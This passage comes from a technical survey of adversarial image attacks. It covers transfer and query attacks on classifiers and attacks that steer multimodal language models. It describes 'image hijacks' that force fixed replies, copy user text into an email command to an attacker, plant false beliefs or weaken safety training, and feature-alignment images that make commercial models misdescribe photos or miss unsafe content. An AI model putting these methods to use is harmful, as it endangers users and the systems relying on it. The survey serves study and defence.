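|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 (convolutional) | 49.0 | 85.4 | 92.9 | 84.6 |
| Inception-v3 (convolutional) | 12.2 | 43.5 | 55.6 | 42.5 |
| ViT-B/16 (transformer) | 2.3 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 13.4 |
| ViT-L/16 (transformer) | 1.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 4.8 |

LinBP nearly always transfers to DenseNet-121 but fails on more than 97% of images for ViT-L/16, where SGM does better. Success also depends on the direction of transfer. With random resizing, 36.7% of the images computed on ViT-B/16 fooled ResNet-50, but only 7.1% of those computed on ResNet-50 fooled ViT-B/16.

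OPS's results on ViT show that newer attacks can cross this gap with a generous budget. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2025) ran nine attacks across 181 models, using the standard budgets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They varied whether the surrogate and the target were "defended", meaning their developers had made them more robust. The table shows average error rates under the most successful attack in each case.

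| Targets | No attack | Undefended surrogate | Defended surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, undefended | 6.0% | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, defended | 12.3% | 16.9% | 29.5% |
| ImageNet, undefended | 24.2% | 71.1% | 56.2% |
| ImageNet, defended | 28.3% | 32.0% | 36.5% |

Ordinary models remain very vulnerable to transfer attacks, even at the standard budgets. Defended models are much more resistant, but earlier studies overstated their resistance by using only undefended surrogates. On CIFAR-10, switching to a defended surrogate raised the damage to defended targets from 4.6 to 17.2 percentage points. The 95.5% figure comes from LGV, an attack that trains the surrogate further and may remove its defence. Most other attacks from defended surrogates did far worse on undefended targets.

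An attacker therefore benefits from knowing whether the target is defended. But in Fenaux and colleagues' game-theoretic analysis, revealing this reduced the defender's accuracy by at most 1.04 percentage points, so keeping it secret adds little protection.

Transfer also reaches beyond classifiers. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) reports that images computed on public CLIP models mislead commercial multimodal models.

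### Why attacks transfer

Goodfellow and colleagues thought adversarial perturbations transfer between models because the perturbations line up with a model's weights, and models trained on the same task learn similar weights. But Liu and colleagues found that the gradients of different ImageNet networks were almost at right angles to one another, as two random directions would be, which seems to contradict this explanation.

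A surrogate model's gradient can be nearly at right angles to the target's and still help an attacker, because images have so many pixel values. Suppose a linear target has 150,528 weights of equal size, and the signs of the surrogate's gradient match the target's for 52% of them. Changing each pixel value according to the surrogate's signs would produce 4% of the maximum possible effect, about 15 times the 0.26% that random signs would typically produce. A weak resemblance could therefore be enough for an attack to transfer, though this calculation doesn't show that it is why attacks transfer in practice.

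Liu and colleagues' explanation is that the networks have similar boundaries around the correct label, even where their gradients differ. They also found a small region of wrong labels close to the photograph in VGG-16 but not in the other networks. An attack that stops in such a region fools only VGG-16, which may be why faint perturbations transfer poorly and stronger ones transfer better.

*RobustBlack* (2024) lists several other explanations for transfer. One is that networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile but predictive patterns, called non-robust features. Another is that perturbations tend to transfer better when they have fewer interactions, meaning that their pixel changes rely less on working in combination, perhaps because a different network easily disrupts a delicate combination. In support of this, Yu and colleagues found that penalising interactions raised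 the success rate of ResNet-50 perturbations against DenseNet-121 from 49% to 77%.

Adversarial images may transfer better if they lie in flat regions, where the loss stays high when the image changes slightly, because switching models may act like a small shift. In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, an attack that looks for flat regions fooled ViT on 68.4% of images, compared with 14.5% for an attack using momentum alone. But *RobustBlack* notes that studies of flatness have produced conflicting results.

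These explanations are compatible, and their importance may vary from one pair of models to another. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) found that sharing a network design mattered more for one attack, while sharing training data and pretraining mattered more for another. It also notes that low transfer may only mean that the attacker chose an unsuitable surrogate. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that ordinary networks rely on small parts of an image, while networks trained on adversarial images use broader regions, which could explain why defended surrogates work better on defended targets.

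An attacker can't use any of these accounts to predict which images will work. *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability* (2025) cites a 2021 study by Katzir and Elovici, who found it nearly impossible to predict reliably whether a particular image would fool an unseen model.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

If the target returns a score for each class, an attacker can measure its gradient without seeing its weights. As *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) describes, the usual aim is to push the correct class's margin over its strongest rival below zero. To find how the margin M depends on pixel value i, the attacker raises and lowers that value by a small amount h:

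gᵢ ≈ [M(x + h·eᵢ) − M(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ is a list with 1 in position i and 0 everywhere else. For the two-pixel classifier described earlier, the margin is 1.0 when the left pixel is 0.6 and the right pixel is 0.4. Changing the left pixel to 0.61 and then to 0.59 gives margins of 1.03 and 0.97, so the gradient for that pixel is 0.06/0.02 = 3. Doing the same for the right pixel gives −2, so four queries recover the exact gradient.

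This method, called finite differences, takes two queries per pixel value. One gradient needs 6,144 queries for a CIFAR-10 picture and 301,056 for an ImageNet picture, so ten PGD steps on an ImageNet picture would take over three million. ZOO, an attack that Chen, Zhang and colleagues published in 2017, reduces the number of queries by measuring only some of the values at each step. Other attacks change all the values at once in a random direction, measure the effect on the margin, and average the results over many directions. Fifty directions take 100 queries. The estimate is rough, but it is good enough because each step only has to make some progress.

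### Square Attack

Square Attack, the black-box part of AutoAttack, skips the gradient estimate. For an L∞ budget, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, in which each colour value moves up or down by the full budget ε.
2. Choose a square at a random position and randomly set each of its colours to ε above or below the original.
3. Submit the image, and keep the change only if the margin falls.
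4. Return to step 2, using smaller squares as the search goes on.

Each proposed change takes one query to test. Like FGSM, the attack uses the full perturbation budget from the start. Square changes work better against convolutional networks than scattered pixel changes would, because the networks' filters respond to small patches.

*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) lists an average of 401 queries and a 99.8% success rate for untargeted Square Attack on ImageNet. Estimating a single gradient by finite differences takes about 750 times as many queries.

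### When the target returns only a label

Most small changes leave the label unchanged, so an attacker who sees only the label can't tell whether they helped. Decision-based attacks get around this by starting from an image that the target model already mislabels and moving it towards the original image. For a targeted attack, the starting point can be a photograph of the chosen class.

The Boundary Attack starts from an image the model mislabels, then takes a random sideways step and a small step towards the original photograph. If the label is still wrong, the attack keeps the new image. Otherwise, it tries again. Over many steps, the image moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels and looks more and more like the original.

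HopSkipJump uses its queries more efficiently. It first finds a point on the boundary by repeatedly halving the distance between a correctly labelled image and a mislabelled one. It then tries many small random changes u₁ … uₙ around that point and computes

direction = (s₁u₁ + … + sₙuₙ) / n

where s is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. The average points roughly away from the correct region. The attack takes a step that way, then halves the distance to the original again to find a closer point on the boundary.

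*One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) reports that targeted attacks of this kind generally need 10,000 to 50,000 queries. Transfer can reduce that number. In the paper's experiment, starting a label-only attack on ResNet-50 from a perturbation computed on CLIP cut the average from 10,522 queries to 2,350. Half of the images needed at most 12 queries, but some still needed thousands, which kept the average high.

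*Accelerating Targeted Hard-Label Adversarial Attacks in Low-Query Black-Box Settings* (2025) proposes starting from a picture of the chosen class and blending the original image into it while preserving the picture's prominent edges. Progress is fast at first but levels off as the attacker makes more queries.

### What queries cost

*From Head to Tail* (2025) puts the price of a commercial face-recognition query at $0.001 or more. The table applies that minimum price to the figures above. The attacks had different goals and budgets, so the comparison is rough.

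| Attack | Target returns | Queries | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer from an existing surrogate | nothing needed | 1, to submit the image | $0.001 |
| Training a surrogate on the target's labels | labels | 800 to 6,400, once for all images | $0.80 to $6.40 |
| Square Attack, untargeted | scores | 401 per image | $0.40 |
| Label-only attack, targeted | labels | 10,000 to 50,000 per image | $10 to $50 |
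| Label-only attack with a transferred start | labels | 2,350 per image | $2.35 |

At these prices, cost is unlikely to stop a motivated attacker. A query limit can be a bigger obstacle. If a service allowed 100 queries a day, Square Attack would take about four days per image, and a label-only attack needing 10,522 queries would take 15 weeks. Half of the attacks with a transferred start would still finish on the first day. An attacker might also get around the limit by spreading queries over many accounts.

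A provider can also look for the attack itself, since the attacker sends many nearly identical images. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (2026) tested a detector of this kind on attacks including Boundary Attack, HopSkipJump and Square Attack. On average, it detected an attack within 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet, well before most of these attacks would succeed. Innocent users can also send similar images, such as successive camera frames, and the paper reports that an earlier detector, Blacklight, could not distinguish these from attacks.

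Fenaux and colleagues consider transfer the most realistic threat because rate limits can largely stop query attacks, while a transferred image needs only one submission. Query monitoring doesn't catch a single image either, because it looks for a sequence of queries. It may also miss attacks that start from a transferred perturbation. In the CLIP experiment, half of these attacks finished within 12 queries, fewer than the detector needed on average.

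## Steering models that answer in words

A classifier picks from a fixed list of labels, so an attacker can at most choose which wrong label it gives. A multimodal model writes whole sentences, and some systems act on what it writes. An attacker who controls the picture may be able to change how the model describes it, or even what the model writes about other things.

### From the text back to the pixels

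Most multimodal models join an image encoder, often CLIP's, to a language model. A small network converts the encoder's output into the form the language model uses for words. The language model takes this and the user's text as input and writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every possible next token.

All three parts are neural networks, so backpropagation can carry a gradient from the answer back to the pixels. The attacker only needs a loss for text. For a chosen sentence with tokens t₁ … tₙ, it is

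L = −[log P(t₁) + log P(t₂ | t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

where every probability also depends on the picture and the user's question. Suppose the attacker wants the answer "A red bus". If the model gives "A" a probability of 0.5, "red" after "A" 0.2, and "bus" after "A red" 0.1, the whole sentence has a probability of 0.01 and the loss is 4.6. Projected gradient descent can then adjust the pixels to make all three words more likely at once, even if the picture contains no bus.

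### Image hijacks

Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Image Hijacks*, a paper that first appeared in 2023, looked for a single image that would control a model's answer whatever the user asked. Their method, behaviour matching, solves

minimise the sum over questions q of L(M(x, q), B(q))

Here M(x, q) is the model's output for image x and question q, and B(q) is the answer the attacker wants. In the simplest case, B(q) is the same sentence for every question. The team optimised images on 52,000 everyday instructions and tested them on 1,000 others. They attacked LLaVA, an open model that combines a CLIP image encoder with Meta's LLaMA-2 language model, and had full access to its weights.

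A second type of image made the model copy the user's text into a command that would email it to the attacker. A third made the model answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome. Writing thousands of example answers consistent with that belief would be hard, so Bailey and colleagues gave the model a prompt saying the tower was in Rome and recorded the resulting probabilities. They then optimised an image to make the model produce the same probabilities without the prompt. Probabilities carry more information than finished answers because the prompt can change them even when the answer stays the same, as with a question about the capital of the United States. The false belief extended beyond the prompt's wording, and the model named the Tiber when asked which river runs beside the tower.

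A fourth type weakened the model's safety training. The table shows how often the other three worked.

| Budget | Fixed sentence | Copying text into an email command | False belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 4/255 | 94% | 80% | 0% |
| 8/255 | 99% | 73% | 5% |
| 16/255 | 99% | 90% | 10% |
| 32/255 | 100% | 96% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 85% |

Bailey and colleagues report success above 80% for every type of attack, but the false-belief attack exceeded 80% only when they put no limit on the change to the image. They also tested it on just 20 questions. The fixed-sentence result is much more reliable, because an answer counted only if it matched the chosen sentence exactly.

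Image attacks worked better than text attacks. A leading text attack of the time, which appended 32 optimised tokens to the user's message, produced the exact sentence 13.5% of the time and never produced a working email command. A likely reason is that pixel values can be changed in small steps, whereas a token can only be swapped for another token.

### Misdescribing a picture and following instructions

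Fixed-sentence images never transferred between LLaVA and BLIP-2, another open model, in either direction. Bailey and colleagues then optimised one image on LLaVA and a third model, InstructBLIP, together. It worked 99.8% of the time on LLaVA and 80.6% on InstructBLIP, but never on BLIP-2. The loss on BLIP-2 fell from about 5 to between 3 and 4, so the image made the sentence more likely, but not likely enough for the model to produce it. The team thought that an image optimised on more models might transfer.

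Later work has also run into this problem. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a paper by Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues whose title refers to "failures to find transferable image jailbreaks" between models of this kind.

Attacks that make a model misdescribe a picture transfer much better to other models. Bailey and colleagues note that these attacks change an image's apparent content, whereas their own tried to hide instructions in it. Encoders trained on similar photographs probably represent a sheep in similar ways, so a perturbation that suggests a sheep to one encoder may suggest it to others. An image that triggers an exact sentence also has to exploit how one particular language model responds to unusual inputs, and there is no reason to expect another language model to respond in the same way. The failures so far don't prove that such images can't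 transfer, but the evidence of transfer is much stronger for attacks that cause misdescriptions.

A wrong description can do harm even without a hidden instruction. Nie and colleagues tested whether GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 could still recognise unsafe images, such as violent ones, after an attack had altered them so that models would mistake them for harmless scenes. GPT-5.5's detection rate fell from 76.3% to 9.1%, and Claude's fell from 65.7% to 1.0%. The models often justified their verdicts by describing innocent scenes, such as a decorated kitchen.

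### Pushing one picture towards another

To make a model misdescribe a photograph, the attacker picks a target image that shows what the model should report. The attacker then changes the photograph until several open encoders represent it much as they represent the target image:

minimise w₁[1 − cos(f₁(x + δ), f₁(z))] + … + wₖ[1 − cos(fₖ(x + δ), fₖ(z))], subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Here x is the photograph, z is the target image, fᵢ(x) is the list of numbers that encoder i produces for x, and wᵢ is that encoder's weight. The cosine (cos) measures how closely two lists point in the same direction. It is 1 when the directions match and 0 when they are at right angles.

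Suppose an encoder represents each image with only two numbers, (3, 1) for the photograph and (1, 3) for the target image. Their cosine is 0.6, so this encoder contributes 0.4 to the loss. If a perturbation changes the photograph's numbers to (2, 3), the cosine rises to 0.96 and the loss falls to 0.04. The photograph's pixels have barely changed, but the encoder now represents it much like the target image. The attack usually takes 300 such steps and then submits the finished image to the hidden model once.

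M-Attack, a 2025 method that many later papers use for comparison, matches the features that three versions of CLIP extract from random crops of the two pictures. Newer attacks differ mainly in which features they match and how they avoid overfitting the surrogate models.

**O-Attack**, by Nie and colleagues, uses the same three surrogates but matches several late layers of each encoder instead of only the last. The team compared CLIP's layers with those of two open multimodal models and found that the final layers were not always the most alike. The attack also pulls the photograph towards captions of the target image and away from captions of the original. At every step it randomly switches off parts of the encoders and penalises perturbations that work well on some encoders but poorly on others. On six commercial models, it succeeded 81.4% of the time with all three surrogates and 60.0%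 with only one.

Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026) introduced **IAU-FOA** in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs*. Encoders describe each small patch of a picture as well as the whole, and this attack groups the patches of each picture into ten clusters and pairs up similar clusters. It gives poorly matched clusters less weight, because a patch of sky may have no counterpart in a picture of a kitchen, and forcing a match would reward accidental similarities that other encoders don't share. It also averages gradients over darker, brighter and differently tinted copies of the image. Its success rate on six commercial models fell from 85.5% to 67.5% without those copies, and to 69.2% without cluster matching.

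*Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) presents **FRA-Attack**, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones. It matches the features that vary sharply from patch to patch, because the smoothly varying ones mostly repeat information already in the encoder's summary of the whole picture. It then filters the fine detail out of the gradient, because that detail tends to reflect the peculiarities of the surrogate.

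Nie and colleagues' attack took about four minutes per image on one consumer graphics card. Bailey and colleagues had allowed up to 12 hours on a data-centre card for each image meant to make a model output a fixed sentence.

### Results on commercial models

The table shows the average success of these attacks at a budget of 16/255, along with an older attack's result in the same test. An attack succeeded if the model's description of the adversarial image was similar enough to its description of the target image.

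| Attack | Commercial models tested | Average success | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| O-Attack | Ten, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 77.1% | M-Attack, 36.2% |
| IAU-FOA | Six, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 75.0% | M-Attack, 34.8% |
| IAU-FOA | Five, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | MPCAttack, 45.2% |
| FRA-Attack | Six, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 59.9% | M-Attack, 34.7% |

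Jia and colleagues ran the tests in the third row in August 2026. Success rates ranged from 55.7% on GPT-5.6 Luna to 81.2% on Gemini 3.7 Flash, with 75.6% on Claude Opus 5. Older attacks succeeded only 25% to 32% of the time on the three GPT-5.6 models, but the new attack roughly doubled those rates. A model's resistance to known attacks is therefore a poor guide to its resistance to new ones.

Some of the models in these tests were cheaper versions. The "Gemini 3.1" that Nie and colleagues tested, for example, was Flash-Lite. Results for one version may not apply to others in the same model family.

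M-Attack's average is nearly the same in three of the four rows, although the three teams tested different sets of models. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) reports results that are hard to reconcile with this. Its attack, VISTA, covers parts of the photograph with grey squares, asks a multimodal model to describe what remains, and concentrates the perturbation where the squares change the description most. VISTA succeeded on 70% of images against Claude Sonnet 4.6, and M-Attack on 9%. Yuan and colleagues measured 77% for M-Attack on the same model, with the same budget and similarity threshold. The two teams used different surrogates, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested 100 pairs of images against Yuan and colleagues' 1,000, but neither difference seems large enough to explain the gap. VISTA's apparent advantage on Claude may be largely due to the older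 attacks' weak results in that one test.

Sample size also matters for Jia and colleagues' attack. It scored 85.5% on the 100 pairs they used to compare its components, but 75.0% on all 1,000 pairs with the same six models.

Extra reasoning doesn't reliably protect a model from these attacks. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded 64% of the time when the model answered directly and 70% when it reasoned at length. Yuan and colleagues found differences of less than three percentage points between the ordinary and reasoning versions of three models. They suggest that the attack corrupts what the model perceives before reasoning starts, so the model reasons from false evidence.

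The altered photographs affect models' answers to questions as well as their captions. When Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models specific questions about the photographs, average accuracy fell from 60.7% to 16.1%.

### What counts as success

A targeted attack on a classifier either produces the chosen label or doesn't, but descriptions can match to different degrees. Researchers therefore have another language model rate the similarity of two descriptions from 0 to 1, and they count scores above a threshold as successes. The results in the table above use a threshold of 0.5. Nie and colleagues instruct the rating model to give 0.5 to 0.7 when the descriptions share a subject but details are missing or the perspective differs, and 0.3 to 0.5 when they share only a general theme.

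Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy used a threshold of 0.3 for their main results and also reported what happens when it rises:

| Model attacked with VISTA | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 97% | 69% | 45% | 28% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 85% | 59% | 40% | 29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% | 31% | 11% | 7% |

FRA-Attack's success on GPT-5.4 similarly falls from 75.4% at a threshold of 0.3 to 44.5% at 0.5. Nie and colleagues found that O-Attack's success approaches zero on many models at the strictest thresholds they tried, up to 0.9.

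A threshold of 0.3 can also count attacks that hardly work as successes. Yuan and colleagues tested SSA-CWA, an older method, which scored at most 1% at the 0.5 threshold on every model except Google's Gemma 3. On Gemma 3 it scored 14% at 0.5 but 66% at 0.3. However, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy asked three people to judge 300 of their results, and the majority verdict agreed with the automatic one at 0.3 in 93.7% of them. The strictest thresholds may therefore reject descriptions that people would accept as matching the target. An attacker who wants a model to report sheep may not care whether it gets the background right.

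The models' descriptions help explain the scores. In one of Nie and colleagues' examples, every model shown described an altered photograph of a butterfly as a person in bed with cats. In another, they altered a picture of a motorboat to make models describe sheep in a field. Most models reported sheep but put them in a truck, a trailer or a boat, and several mentioned the "Yamaha" lettering from the original photograph. A few models called such pictures surreal or digitally edited, which suggests that some can detect that something is wrong even while describing the false content.

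### How visible the changes are

With a limit of 16/255, a red value of 120 can change to any value from 104 to 136. The attacks are much weaker when the altered image has to stay closer to the original.

| Budget | FRA-Attack, three models | O-Attack, six models |
|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 4.0% | not reported |
| 8/255 | 28.3% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | not reported | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 60.0% | 81.4% |
| 32/255 | 80.0% | not reported |

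Researchers in this area often call their perturbations imperceptible, usually based on pixel distances. Nie and colleagues, and Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, report distances at 16/255 that correspond to a typical change of about 8 to 11 steps per colour value. Changes of that size are easy to miss in foliage or a crowd, but would probably show as a faint texture on a clear sky or a plain wall. People might not notice them when glancing at a photograph online, but probably would if they compared it with the original.

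### Agents that read screenshots

Some AI agents look at screenshots and write commands to click, type or send messages. Bailey and colleagues designed part of their study around such an agent. If an image on a web page can control what the model writes, it can also control what the agent does.

A website's owner controls only part of the user's screen, so the team limited some attacks to a square patch. When the patch was in a fixed position, a 60-by-60-pixel square (about 7% of LLaVA's input) produced the chosen sentence 95% of the time, but a 40-by-40 square never did. The email command required a larger patch, succeeding 4% of the time at 60 by 60 and 79% at 80 by 80.

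An attacker often can't predict where an image will appear, because users scroll and resize their windows. When the patch could appear anywhere, it had to cover 51% of the picture to produce the sentence 98% of the time, and a patch covering 29% always failed. The patch for the email command worked only 36% of the time, even when it covered four-fifths of the picture.

These results come from one open model, required full access to its weights, and belong to a type of attack that has transferred poorly, so they don't show that a small picture on a web page can take over a current commercial agent. The feature-alignment attacks do transfer, but researchers have mostly tested them on photographs. Yuan and colleagues warn that their method was not designed for screenshots full of text, whose sharp edges may not suit the way it separates coarse and fine patterns. An agent could still act on a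 false description of a photograph, for example by buying the wrong product.

### Defences

Most defences tried against these attacks process the image before it reaches the model. Jia and colleagues tested six on commercial models, using 100 pairs of images. The attack's average success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression, 77.8% with fewer colour levels, and 60.5% with a filter that replaces each pixel value with the median of its neighbourhood. The strongest defence, a learned cleaning method called DISCO, reduced it to 58.7%. The attack was not designed to get past any of these defences, so an adaptive attack would probably succeed more often.

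Bailey and colleagues found that image hijacks using a movable patch survived heavy JPEG compression and strong added noise. The patches had developed recognisable shapes, including objects and pieces of text, which compression and noise tend to leave intact. Making an attack work in any position therefore also made it harder to remove, but obvious to people.

Developers can also change the encoder itself by fine-tuning it on adversarial images:

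minimise over f′ the average of max ‖f′(x + δ) − f(x)‖², with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

f is the original encoder and f′ is the new one. For each training picture, the inner step finds the perturbation that moves the new encoder's output furthest from the original encoder's output for the clean picture. The outer step adjusts the new encoder to reduce that distance. Since clean pictures keep nearly the same representation, the developer can put the new encoder into an existing multimodal model without retraining the language model.

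This approach counters feature-alignment attacks by making it hard for an attacker to move the representation far within the budget. It protects less well against patches or larger changes, which fall outside the budget used in training. A fair test would also need fine-tuned encoders among the attacker's surrogates. Fenaux and colleagues found that defended surrogates work better against defended classifiers, and the same may be true for encoders.

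## Why small changes fool image models

Adversarial images are much easier to compute than to explain. Szegedy and colleagues, who found the first ones for deep networks, thought these images lay in rare "pockets" of pixel space, according to *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020). Researchers have since proposed many other explanations, but the field still has no consensus, according to Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli's *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026).

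### Small changes that add up

The best-known early explanation, which underlies the fast gradient sign method, is that models behave linearly enough for thousands of tiny changes to add up to a large change in a score. Goodfellow and colleagues compared this to accidental steganography, because a linear model responds to the pattern that matches its weights even when other patterns in the picture are far stronger. The explanation also covers softmax regression, which is vulnerable despite having no hidden layers.

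However, linearity and high dimension don't produce adversarial images on their own. *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) describes a task in which a classifier has to tell all-white pictures from all-black ones. Suppose white is +1, black is −1, and a linear classifier adds up a picture's 3,072 values. A white picture scores 3,072, and lowering every value by 0.03 reduces that score by only about 92. The effect of the perturbation grows with the number of pixels, but the original score grows in proportion.

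*Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) gives the general condition. For a linear classifier with weights w that changes its answer when the score w·x crosses zero, the L2 distance from image x to the boundary is

|w·x| / ‖w‖

A small perturbation can change the answer only if the score is small compared with the length of the weight vector. A score that small is very likely in high dimensions if the weights point in a random direction, but training doesn't choose weights at random.

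Networks are also less linear than the linear explanation suggests. If the loss were exactly linear within the budget, the first gradient would give the best perturbation, and PGD would do no better than a single step. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests linearity directly. ReLU networks are exactly linear only within separate regions of pixel space, so the paper takes the linear explanation to predict that an image and its adversarial version share a region. They didn't, and the network was less linear along the path between them than along a path in a random direction. This rules out exact linearity, but a network can stay nearly linear along a path that crosses many regions if the slope changes little at each crossing, so the linear explanation may still be a fair approximation over short distances. It doesn't explain why training produces weights that respond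 so strongly to patterns people can't see.

### Tilted boundaries

Tanay and Griffin (2016) argue in *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* that the boundary between two classes can tilt until it lies very close to the training images, in directions along which those images hardly vary.

For example, suppose the left pixel is 0.8 in every picture of a cat and 0.2 in every picture of a dog, while the right pixel is 0.5 in both. A classifier that answers "cat" when the left pixel exceeds 0.5 makes no mistakes, and an attacker has to change the left pixel by 0.3 to fool it. Another classifier answers "cat" when

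left + 20 × (right − 0.5) > 0.5

This classifier also makes no mistakes on these pictures, but lowering the right pixel by just over 0.015 changes its label for a cat picture from cat to dog. Measuring accuracy on ordinary pictures would not reveal this difference between the two classifiers.

A related idea is that networks work well on natural images but fail on images just outside that set. This can't be the whole explanation because, as Salvatore and colleagues note, other researchers have found adversarial images within the set. Tilting also leaves open whether the extra weight on the right pixel is an accident of training or whether that pixel carries faint but real information about the label.

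### Predictive patterns that people can't see

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the information is real. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. With two classes, written y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees after the worst perturbation within the budget:

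E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature helps a model classify images, but a small change to the image can make it point to the wrong class. Suppose a faint texture has a strength of +0.02 in every cat picture and −0.02 in every dog picture. Its sign identifies the animal perfectly, but an attacker who can shift the strength by 0.03 can flip the sign. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not discourage a network from using the texture.

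To test whether photographs contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues trained networks on images whose labels looked wrong:

1. Take each training image and choose a wrong label for it.
2. Use an ordinary network to compute a small perturbation that makes it give that label.
3. Store the altered image with the wrong label, so that a picture of a cat might now have the label "dog".
4. Train a new network from scratch on these images.
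5. Test it on unaltered images with their correct labels.

They chose the wrong labels either at random or by a fixed rule that gave every image of one class the same wrong label. Restricted ImageNet is a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 accuracy | Restricted ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Adversarial images, random wrong labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
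| Adversarial images, fixed wrong labels | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The fixed rule is the harder test because everything a person can see in the training images points to the wrong answer. If every cat is labeled "dog", a network that learns what cats look like will call real cats dogs. The new network could classify real cats correctly only by learning from the perturbations, so these must contain patterns that also occur in ordinary photographs of the target class.

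Ilyas and colleagues also tested whether non-robust features could explain transfer. They trained five network designs on the fixed-label images. The original network's adversarial images most often fooled the designs that had learned the most from this training.

### The published replies

In August 2019, the journal *Distill* published several replies with new experiments. In one of them, *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) asked whether the perturbations contained faint traces of robust features. A linear model that could use only robust features scored 23.5% after training on the random-label images, so part of that result does come from such traces. The matching CIFAR-10 accuracy is 63.3%, not the 88% Goh uses for comparison, which is the Restricted ImageNet figure. On the fixed-label images, the same linear model scored 6.81%, which is worse than guessing, so these traces do not explain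 the fixed-label result.

Eric Wallace suggested that the new network was just copying the old one through its labels, as networks can also do with other mislabelled data. In *Discussion and Author Responses*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied that the new network can't be copying the old one's weights, because the experiment works even when the two have different designs. They argued that copying the old network's features would support their theory, because features useless on real photographs would not have produced good test accuracy.

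Nakkiran showed that some adversarial images contain no useful patterns. He searched for perturbations that fool one network while ten others, trained from different random starting weights, still give the correct label. He then repeated the fixed-label experiment with perturbations limited to 8/255.

| Attack | Adversarial images that fool a newly trained network | Accuracy after training on them, correct labels | Accuracy after training on them, shifted labels |
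|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |

In the last column, an answer is right if it follows the fixed rule, for example by calling a cat a dog. The new network trained on Nakkiran's images learned to recognise the visible objects and give them the wrong names, but it learned nothing about real photographs from the perturbations.

Nakkiran also used the black and white pictures to show that fragility can arise without non-robust features in the data. On this task, a simple linear classifier withstands any change of up to 0.9 per value. He trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, on 10,000 of these pictures, a tenth of them mislabelled, until it fitted 99.9% of the training labels. A perturbation of 0.01 per value then changed its classification of almost every test picture. The network was still robust after one pass through the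 training data, so it seems to have become fragile while fitting the wrong labels.

Engstrom and colleagues accepted both results. They said they had claimed only that many adversarial images come from useful features, not that all do, so fixing flaws in the networks would not be enough.

### How many attacks use real patterns

*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) measured how common the two kinds of attack are. It calls an adversarial image a "bug" if it exploits a quirk of one network instead of a pattern in the data. For each attacked network, the researchers trained four more with the same design but different random starting weights. They measured how much the perturbation changed the four networks' average output, on a scale where 1 is the typical difference between real images of the two classes. In the table, a successful attack counts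 as a bug if the change was below 0.1.

| Budget | Bugs, ordinary CIFAR-10 network | Bugs, network trained on adversarial images |
|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | 3.5% |

Most successful attacks on the ordinary network were bugs when the budget was tiny, but almost none were at the standard budget of 8/255. Both mechanisms therefore exist, and their shares depend on how much the attacker can change the image. The measure assumes that whatever fools all five networks is a pattern in the data. However, networks with the same design might also share a flaw unrelated to the data, and the measure would count attacks on that flaw as attacks on real patterns.

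A second experiment provides good evidence that the two weaknesses are separate. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) is a training method that looks for weights whose loss stays low when the weights change slightly. It cut the share of bugs at 1/255 from 64.3% to 27.8%. But the perturbation needed to change the patterns that the networks share stayed at about 3.3 colour steps, compared with 13 for networks trained on adversarial images.

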